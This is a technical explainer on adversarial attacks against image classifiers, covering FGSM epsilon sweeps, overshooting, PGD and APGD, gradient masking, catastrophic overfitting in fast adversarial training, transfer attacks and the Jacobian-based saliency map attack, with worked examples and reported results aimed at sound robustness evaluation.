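### Running a sweep

An epsilon sweep tests several step lengths in the direction that the attack has chosen. For each test image, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original image.
2. Take its sign, which fixes the direction.
3. For each ε on a list, add ε times this direction to the original image and clip the result.
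4. Record whether the classifier still gives the correct label.

The accuracy at each ε is the fraction of test images classified correctly. Every step starts from the original image, so the sweep tests points along one straight line, except where clipping stops a feature from changing further. The sweep needs one gradient per image and one classification of that image per ε. Grosse and colleagues also use ε to set the strength of the attack on Gaussian process classifiers.

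Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial includes a complete epsilon sweep for a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST test images. Images that the network misclassified before the attack count as errors at every epsilon.

| ε | Correct out of 10,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,912 | 99.12% |
| 0.05 | 9,605 | 96.05% |
| 0.1 | 8,743 | 87.43% |
| 0.15 | 7,108 | 71.08% |
| 0.2 | 4,859 | 48.59% |
| 0.25 | 2,718 | 27.18% |
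| 0.3 | 1,411 | 14.11% |

Equal increases in ε lower accuracy by very different amounts. The first 0.05 lowers it by about three percentage points, while the step from 0.15 to 0.2 lowers it by more than 22. A comparison at a single ε could therefore make this network look highly robust, as at 0.05, or highly vulnerable, as at 0.3. Inkawhich notes that the changes to the images start to be visible at 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, though people can still identify the digits.

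### Three ways to report a sweep

Inkawhich's table gives the accuracy after a step of exactly ε. An image counts as correct at ε = 0.2 if the classifier labels it correctly after a step of that size, even if a step of 0.1 fooled the classifier.

An evaluator can instead report accuracy against any tested step up to ε. An image then counts as correct at 0.2 only if the model classified it correctly at every tested step of 0.2 or less. This requires no extra model runs, because the evaluator already has the predicted labels from the sweep.

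The third option is to report the smallest ε that succeeds on each image. *Foolbox* (2017), a library of attacks, computes the gradient once and searches for the shortest step that changes the label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library, offers a version that increases ε in equal increments until the label changes or ε passes a maximum. Carlini and Wagner also searched for the smallest successful ε when they compared the fast gradient sign method with their own attacks, and recorded a failure if no ε worked. The resulting distances give a robustness curve by the same counting rule as any minimum-norm attack. But the search follows only one direction from each image, so a much smaller perturbation may exist in another.

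These reports agree if every image stays misclassified once a step has fooled the classifier. They can differ greatly if it doesn't.

### Overshooting

Suppose that the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit changes with the step length t as

margin(t) = 3 − 80t + 400t²

The label is wrong when the margin is negative, which happens only between t = 0.05 and t = 0.15. A step of 0.1 succeeds, with a margin of −1. A step of 0.2 crosses the region of the wrong class and comes out on the other side, where the margin is back to 3. This overshoot cannot be predicted from the gradient at the start, which gives a linear approximation of 3 − 80t for the margin, or −5 at 0.1 and −13 at 0.2. The approximation leaves out the curvature term, and doubling the step makes the resulting error four times as large.

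Now add a second image, whose label is wrong at every step from 0.25 upwards. A sweep of the two images gives these results:

| ε | First image | Second image | Accuracy at exactly ε | Accuracy against any tested step up to ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Wrong | Correct | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | Correct | Correct | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Correct | Wrong | 50% | 0% |

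The accuracy at exactly ε rises from 50% to 100% between 0.1 and 0.2. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark, specifies that robust accuracy covers every allowed perturbation. A budget of 0.2 allows everything that a budget of 0.1 allows, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues suspect a flaw in any attack whose success rate falls as the budget grows. The fast gradient sign method may show this pattern simply because it always uses the whole of ε.

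Accuracy cannot rise with epsilon if an image counts as correct only when the model labels it correctly at every step size tested up to that epsilon. However, only a fine enough grid will find the first image's adversarial examples. A sweep at 0.2 and 0.4 would miss them, as would a binary search between 0 and 0.4, which would try 0.2, find the correct label and then test only larger steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over budgets to save computation. This works for an attack that can use less than its full budget and reliably finds any adversarial example within it, but not for one that must use the whole budget in a single step.

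Goodfellow and colleagues did not expect overshooting to be common. For an image of a 4, they plotted a maxout network's ten logits along the attack direction. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide range of ε. They concluded that almost any sufficiently long step in the right direction succeeds. However, the plot covered only one image and one normally trained network.

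Dong and colleagues found a different pattern on ImageNet photographs. They attacked the Inception v3 network on 1,000 images with budgets from 1/255 to 40/255. The one-step success rate was 72.3% at 16/255 and fell at large budgets, whereas iterative attacks soon reached 100%. Adversarial examples therefore existed within those budgets, but the single step missed them. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the linear approximation failing over long steps.

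Adversarial training on one-step attacks can produce overshooting on a much larger scale. In catastrophic overfitting, a network still resists the one-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to iterative attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) examined one case batch by batch. At batches 240 and 360, no step along the attack direction worked. Between batches 392 and 784, steps of 20% of the usual length became more effective than full steps, and accuracy under a ten-step attack remained at zero. The network had probably formed a new boundary around the fully perturbed images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) similarly suggests that such networks learn to handle images near the edge of the budget instead of all images within it.

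*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the result as a model that appears robust at the maximum perturbation but fails at a smaller one. A one-step test at the training budget alone would give this network a high score. A sweep would show accuracy dipping at small ε and recovering near the training budget, though at batches 240 and 360 it would have shown no such dip.

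### The two ends of a sweep

At very small ε, the linear approximation is nearly exact, so the start of the accuracy curve depends on the slope of the loss at the test images. Accuracy falls early if many images have small margins and steep slopes. A flat start shows only that the classifier changes little very close to these images, and it could still change sharply a little further away.

The high end of the sweep provides a check on the attack that requires no knowledge of the classifier. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the classifier must give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at this ε can't exceed 10%. If the sweep shows 40%, the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images.

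The fast gradient sign method can fail this check because it doesn't set pixels to grey. With ε = 0.5, it moves a pixel at 0.2 to either 0.7 or, after clipping, 0. Passing the check is only weak evidence of a good attack, since an attack can succeed at 0.5 and still miss most adversarial examples at 8/255. The check is also lenient for colour photographs. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They give a similar limit for L2 attacks on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can have a median minimum adversarial distance above 9.

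*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses ε sweeps to check a proposed defence. The average loss under the one-step attack rose steadily with ε, and accuracy under a seven-step attack fell to zero at large ε. The paper takes the second result as a sign that there was no gradient masking. That conclusion is too strong, because zero accuracy at a large ε doesn't show that the attack worked well at the smaller values the defence was meant to withstand. The average loss can also rise even if the one-step attack overshoots on some images.

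### When one step is enough

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation within an L-infinity budget. If the gradient in the four-feature example came from a logistic regression that gave the correct class a probability of 80%, the weights would be (−20, 10, −10, 5) and the score for the correct class would be 1.39. A sign step of 0.1 would lower the score by 0.1 × (20 + 10 + 10 + 5) = 4.5, to −3.11, and raise the loss by 2.93.

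The linear approximation gave a rise of only 0.9, which was too low because even a linear classifier has a curved loss. The direction is still the best one, since the loss always rises as the score falls, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers the score further. Longer steps keep lowering the score, so the attack can't overshoot. The smallest successful step is exactly the L-infinity distance to the boundary, 1.39 / 45, or about 0.031.

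This guarantee only partly holds for a linear classifier with more than two classes. The gradient of the loss mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, and the sign of that mixture need not be the shortest route to any of them. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the input changes, so even the best initial direction may become a poor one.

Saturation causes a different kind of failure, in which the gradient becomes exactly zero. The sign step moves a pixel as far for a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ as for a gradient of 1, but a gradient of zero doesn't move it at all. Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation made logits about 100 times larger. If the correct class's logit is 2 higher than another's, the softmax gives the other class a probability of 12%. Scaling the logits by 100 widens the gap to 200 and reduces that probability to about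 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

On images where the gradient is zero, every step in the sweep leaves the input unchanged, so accuracy stays flat up to ε = 0.5. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradients, and the same change would make another early attack work on distilled networks, where it had failed. The fast gradient sign method still failed after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

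## From one gradient step to many

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each short step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. It takes more computation than the fast gradient sign method but is usually much stronger. Comparing one-step and iterative results can also show that a network's apparent robustness is false.

### The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method repeats the sign step with a step size α smaller than ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, define it as

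x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(gₖ))

where gₖ is the gradient of the loss at xₖ. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip returns it to the edge of the budget. They used steps of 1/255, and 20 of them for a budget of 16/255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends this to other distances and usually adds a random start:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
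2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move by α in the best direction for the chosen distance, which is sign(g) for L-infinity and g / ‖g‖₂ for L2.
4. If the total perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed one.
5. Clip the features to their valid range and return to step 2, until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The projections are simple:

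L-infinity: replace each δᵢ with max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

L2: if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, replace δ with δ × ε / ‖δ‖₂

For example, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has an L2 length of 0.5. Truncating it to fit an L-infinity budget of 0.2 gives (0.2, −0.2), which changes its direction. Halving it to fit an L2 budget of 0.25 gives (0.15, −0.2) and preserves its direction. Many papers also call the basic iterative method "PGD" and add the number of steps to the name, so PGD-10 takes ten steps.

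An attack's steps and projection should use the same distance measure the evaluator reports. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. On every network and defence, L-infinity PGD was the strongest attack when they measured perturbations in L-infinity, and L2 PGD was the strongest in L2. They mostly used one library's default settings, so tuning might have changed the ranking of the other attacks.

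### What a fresh gradient adds

Suppose that two features affect a classifier's margin as follows, and the L-infinity budget is 0.1:

margin = 0.25 − 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 20δ₁δ₂

At the original image, raising either feature lowers the margin. The one-step attack therefore raises both by 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.15 and the label unchanged. But once δ₁ passes 0.05, the last term outweighs the third, and raising δ₂ increases the margin. An iterative attack with α = 0.02, starting from the original image, can respond to this:

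| Steps taken | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 11 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

After the third step, the gradient for the second feature has changed sign, so the attack starts moving that feature in the opposite direction. The projection holds the first feature at 0.1. The label changes at the ninth step, and the attack ends at the most damaging perturbation in the budget. Five steps would have reached the edge of the budget without changing the label, so the attack needs extra steps to reverse direction.

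Short steps also reduce the risk of overshooting, because the attack can stop inside a narrow region of the wrong class.

### Restarts and automatic step sizes

PGD can still end at a perturbation that no small step improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere within the budget. Evaluators therefore run it from several random starting points and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that restarts explore more of the input space and so help most attacks, especially against networks trained for robustness.

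PGD's step size may need careful adjustment for each new network, because small steps may not get far enough and large ones can jump back and forth across the best region. Auto-projected gradient descent (APGD), which supplies two of AutoAttack's four attacks, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. Each update also includes part of the previous movement. The evaluator still chooses the number of steps and restarts.

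A better step size doesn't help if very large logits have reduced the gradient to zero, as in distilled networks. For this reason, one of AutoAttack's two versions of APGD uses a loss based on ratios of logit differences, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it.

### Label leaking

Adversarial training with PGD-10 computes ten input gradients per batch, while training with a one-step attack computes one. However, one-step training can produce a network that resists only one-step attacks.

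Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks on a mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet images. One network's attacked images came from the fast gradient sign method, and another's came from a targeted version that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives the networks' accuracy at four L-infinity budgets.

| Training attack | Test attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
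|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Fast gradient sign | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step, least likely class | One-step, least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| One-step, least likely class | Iterative, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| One-step, least likely class | Basic iterative | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

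In the first row, the network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the true label. They recommend computing the gradient for the network's predicted label instead.

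Their explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect for attacks computed without true labels. It suggests that the gradient can reverse within a short distance of the image, so a step intended to raise the loss lowers it. Under either explanation, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones means that the attack is making the images easier to classify.

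The second network shows no label leaking, but its robustness to the one-step attack is just as misleading. At 16/255 its accuracy was 73.9% against that attack and 1.5% against the iterative version. Iterative attacks can also differ widely, since the basic iterative method only reduced the network's accuracy to 23.2%. The same method reduced the accuracy of a network with standard training to 25.9%, whereas Dong and colleagues' iterative attacks soon reached 100% success on the same architecture. The accuracies measured with the basic iterative method are therefore probably loose upper bounds on robustness.

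### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why one-step training can fail this way. A network can lower its loss on the attack's examples by resisting every perturbation within the budget, or by curving its loss surface near the training images so that the gradient points the attack in a poor direction. In the second case, the training loss is low because the attack has become weak.

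The experiments used ImageNet networks and a budget of 16/256. One attack uses half the budget for a random move and the other half for a single gradient step from the new point. The table shows accuracy, converted from the reported error rates.

| Network | One step | Random move, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard training | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
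| Inception ResNet v2, standard training | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

Taking a random step before the gradient step halved the accuracy of the adversarially trained Inception v3. This attack was also stronger than one with two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image.

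The adversarially trained network had a larger average gradient than the standard network, 0.17 against 0.10, so its loss had not become flat. But the one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on the standard network. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, giving Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the standard Inception v3. If the network had only memorised how to resist this attack, its examples should still have worked against other networks.

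Training with the random move did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way for 100 epochs had over 90% accuracy against the same attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (2020) found that accuracy against PGD could abruptly drop to 0%, even on the training data, and named this catastrophic overfitting. It proposed checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when that accuracy falls. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained with the fast gradient sign method and no early stopping finished with 0.00% adversarial accuracy, compared with 50.48% for one trained with PGD-10.

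Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a CIFAR-10 network through the collapse. Its accuracy against PGD-10 at 8/255 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while it continued to resist the one-step attack. In a finer-grained run, two checkpoints 100 batches apart gave the following results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
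| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity of the one-step and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. By the second checkpoint, the training attack was contributing almost nothing, so the network was effectively training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

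After the collapse, the network's robust accuracy was 86% against a three-step attack with steps of 2/255. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, so an attack that starts from the original image never reaches the edge of the 8/255 budget. An evaluator who replaced a one-step attack with this one could have concluded that the network had become more robust.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, at several values of ε. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high again at 6/255. When they stepped in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that have a fixed, fairly large size and too little variety. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder form ten years earlier, when networks trained at one ε became robust only to that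 value, so they chose ε at random for each training image.

### Collapse under L2, Lp and L0 budgets

Most work on catastrophic overfitting uses L-infinity. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, compared it with L2 and intermediate distances. The general Lp norm raises each |δᵢ| to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Its one-step attack is

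δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q − 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Setting p = 2 gives the L2 step, and the step approaches the sign step as p grows. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed but L2 training at 32/255 did not. Values of p from about 32 upwards delayed the collapse, while small values prevented it but gave less robustness.

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few features. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)², which ranges from 1, when one feature has all the gradient, to n, when all n features have equal shares. For the gradient (4, −2, 2, −1) used earlier, it is (9/5)² = 3.24 out of 4. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the cosine between the L2 and sign steps, here 0.9. The cosine is low when the gradient is concentrated, because the sign step makes full-sized changes to many features that barely affect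 the loss. In their experiments, the measure dropped sharply as the collapse began.

This timing doesn't show that concentration is the cause, since it could be another symptom of the distorted loss. The comparison of distances also mixes the effect of p with the effect of perturbation length. A sign step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the L2 budget of 32/255. At a fixed ε, lowering p shortens the longest possible perturbation, so some of the benefit may come from shorter steps.

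Their remedy is to choose p separately for each training image and lower it when the gradient is concentrated. The table compares ImageNet networks under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Fast gradient sign with a random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| One step with adaptive p | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

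At 2/255, plain one-step training did as well as the alternatives, so a test at that budget alone would not have revealed the collapse at 6/255.

L0 training fails for a different reason. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on a one-step attack limited to 20 pixels. The network had 77.5% accuracy on clean images and 90.4% against the training attack, but 0.0% against Sparse-AutoAttack, a bundle of strong L0 attacks. Shrinking the one-step perturbations did not expose the weakness, as accuracy fell only to 69.1%, its lowest value, when they were a fifth of their full size. The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, so changing them by a different amount could not fix the attack.

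Methods that adjust step sizes or align gradients therefore help little under L0. Even training with 20 steps collapsed unless each attack stopped once it changed the label. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights caused larger jumps in the loss under L0 than under L1, L2 or L-infinity. They smoothed the loss by training on soft labels, which give some probability to the other classes. Their best one-step method, which also added random noise to the images, reached 63.0% accuracy against Sparse-AutoAttack after 50 minutes of training. The best 20-step method reached 65.5% after more than five hours.

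### Causes and prevention

The L-infinity studies agree on what happens during the collapse but not on what starts it. The loss bends sharply near the training images, the one-step attack stops finding damaging perturbations, and training no longer penalises reduced robustness.

Random starts were the first widely used remedy. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that they work by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate, and that variety among the examples is not crucial, though Teymourian and colleagues consider it important. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that random starts let training recover from brief collapses. In its experiments, a few batches of PGD training at each collapse had the same effect. Random starts often only postpone the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial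 Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Teymourian and colleagues' method compares the gradients before and after the attack step, and shortens later steps when the two disagree. Training already computes both gradients, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In one run, a related measure of agreement began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before one-step and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

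To find the cause, Pan compared the network's weights after the collapse with their running average, which had stayed robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to return the weights to the average. His remedy resets the weights to their average when accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value.

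On CIFAR-10, Pan combined this reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with weight averaging, and took about half as long. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset did not work for plain fast gradient sign training, because the average drifted there too.

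### When attacks disagree

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that iterative attacks do at least as well as one-step attacks at the same budget. An iterative attack can fail on an individual image where the one-step attack succeeds, because it follows a different path. If it does worse over a whole test set, the step size may be wrong, the attack may have too few steps, or the network may be masking its gradients. An evaluator should count an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

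An iterative attack that does far better than one step passes this check, but it makes the one-step score useless as a measure of robustness. A moderate difference is normal. In Tramèr and colleagues' results, a second step lowered the standard Inception v3's accuracy from 30.4% to 13.7%. Tracking the difference during training is more informative. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that one-step and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts early in one-step training, but that a large gap opened once the network began to mask its gradients. With PGD training, the gap stayed small.

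Transfer attacks provide another check, since they shouldn't beat a direct attack. They beat it slightly on Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and by much more on Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. The direct one-step attack on Inception v3 produced an error rate of 26.6%, while examples computed on Inception v4 produced 36.3%.

These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. One collapsed network in Pan's experiments kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images while it lost its robustness on the test images.

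### Why one-step examples sometimes transfer better

An iterative attack may be stronger against the network it targets and weaker against others. Kurakin and colleagues computed examples on one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second with different random starting weights, at a budget of 16/255. They reported the results in two ways:

| Attack | Error rate on the first network | Error rate on the second network | Share of successful examples that also fooled the second |
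|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The one-step attack has a clear advantage over the basic iterative method in the last column, but the error rates on the second network are almost equal. The two measures differ because the last column counts only images on which the attack fooled the first network. The one-step attack succeeded on fewer images, and these were probably easier to attack. Across all pairs of different networks in the study, its advantage in error rate ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points. The advantage was larger when an error meant that the true label was not among the five highest-scoring classes. For the pair in the table, this error rate was 28% for the one-step attack and 17% for the iterative method.

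Tramèr and colleagues also found that one-step examples were the strongest transfer attacks in their tests. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network they run on. Extra steps can exploit small irregularities in that network's loss that other networks don't share.

Later methods removed the disadvantage. Dong and colleagues added momentum, replacing the current gradient with a running total:

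Gₖ₊₁ = μGₖ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(Gₖ₊₁))

The number μ controls how much of the earlier total remains. Directions that persist from step to step build up in the total, while those that keep reversing cancel out. With examples computed on Inception v3 and a budget of 16/255, the one-step attack fooled Inception v4 on about 28% of images, the ordinary iterative attack on 23%, and the momentum version on 49%. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes a trade-off between strength and transfer as usual for iterative attacks. Dong and colleagues' results show that this trade-off can be avoided, since the momentum attack also fooled Inception v3 on essentially every image.

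## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack and changes to few features

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Papernot and colleagues designed as a targeted attack, changes a few features as far as their limits allow. This keeps the L0 distance low but lets the L-infinity distance reach its maximum. Gradient sign attacks instead change nearly every feature by a small amount.

### How the attack picks features

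The gradient of the loss has one number per feature, while the Jacobian is a table with one number for each pair of class and feature. Its entry ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the logit of class j changes as feature i increases. For MNIST, with ten classes and 784 features, the table has 7,840 entries.

Let t be the target class. For two features p and q, the attack computes

α = ∂Zₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Zₜ/∂x_q

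β = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xₚ + ∂Zⱼ/∂x_q over every class j except t

Here α estimates how fast the target's logit rises when both features increase, and β estimates how fast the other logits rise in total. A useful pair has a positive α and a negative β, and its score is −α × β. All other pairs score zero. The attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of features that are still available.
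3. Raise both features of the best pair to their maximum value of 1.
4. Remove them from the list of available features.
5. Stop if the classifier now gives the target label, if the number of changed features has reached a cap, or if no useful pair remains. Otherwise return to step 1.

A second version lowers features to 0 and reverses the two sign conditions. Papernot and colleagues scored features in pairs because few single features meet both conditions. If one feature in a pair narrowly fails a condition, the other can make up for it.

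### One selection step

Suppose an image has four features, all at 0, and a network gives its three classes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The label is class 1, and the attacker wants class 2. The Jacobian is as follows, with the two non-target classes added together in the last column:

| Feature | Class 1 | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 | Classes 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
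| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

For features 1 and 2, α = 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and β = 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.9, which gives a score of 2.47. Neither feature would qualify alone, because feature 1 slightly raises the other classes and feature 2 lowers the target. The next table lists the scores for all six pairs. Its last column gives the target's lead over class 1 after the change, assuming the derivatives stay constant.

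| Pair | α | β | Score | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.3 | −1.9 | 2.47 | −0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | −2.6 | 1.56 | −0.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.23 | −1.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

The attack first changes features 1 and 2, but the label stays the same. It then changes the only two left, features 3 and 4, and reaches the target label with all four features altered. Changing feature 3 alone would have been enough, since that lowers class 1 to 1.2 and raises the target to 1.8. Features 1 and 2 scored highest because of class 3, which was never close to becoming the label.

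### The original MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and targeted all nine wrong labels for each image, making 270,000 attacks in total. They capped changes at 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels.

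The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time. Successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Including failed attacks raises the average to 4.44%. A higher cap would have made little difference to the success rate.

These averages hide large differences between digits. Other digits were hardest to turn into a 1 or a 7, and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average, but this doesn't show that darkening is more efficient, because the figure excludes the 35.3% of attempts that failed.

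Papernot and colleagues also asked people to label the altered digits. Participants correctly labelled 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The cap kept most of this attack's images readable, but Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits show that changing far fewer pixels in other ways can mislead people.

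### Few changes, but not the fewest

The attack is iterative because it recomputes the Jacobian after changing each pair of features. Pushing features to their limits is useful because a larger change to each feature usually means that fewer features have to change. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, measured this trade-off with a version that can raise or lower pixels and in which any wrong label counts as success. On MNIST, full-sized changes altered 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 length of 3.04. When each step changed a pixel by 0.1, up to a total of 0.5, the attack altered 31.5 pixels on average, with an L2 length of 1.71.

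Minimising the L0 distance exactly is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. The saliency map attack makes the problem manageable by choosing the pair of features that looks best at each step and never reconsidering it. In the worked example, features 1 and 2 stay changed even though they turn out to be unnecessary. Because the attack changes two features at a time, it can also change one feature too many even when its other choices are good. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack instead starts with every pixel available to change and rules out those that matter least.

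Full-sized changes also make the scores unreliable. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the step, so changing a pixel by 1 can produce about 1,000 times the error of changing it by 8/255.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well gradients predict the effect of changing one more pixel completely. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and slightly negative on a standard CIFAR-10 network. The paper's own attack uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap in and out, but keeps a swap only if the loss shows that it helped. When the attack kept every swap instead, 9 to 29 percentage points more images stayed correctly classified. The saliency map attack also keeps every change, and it can't swap a pixel back out.

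### Logits or probabilities

In the original experiments, Papernot and colleagues computed the derivatives from the logits because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme. They later used the softmax probabilities when they tested defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner named the two versions JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities).

Switching to probabilities simplifies the score. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target's probability equals the total decrease in the other classes' probabilities. This makes β equal to −α and the score equal to α², so the best pair is the two features that raise the target's probability fastest. In the worked example these are features 1 and 3, and changing them produces the target label in one step.

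The logit version counts changes that have no effect on the label. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises β. Carlini and Wagner point out that the attack may skip a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 because it would also raise the least likely class's logit by 15.

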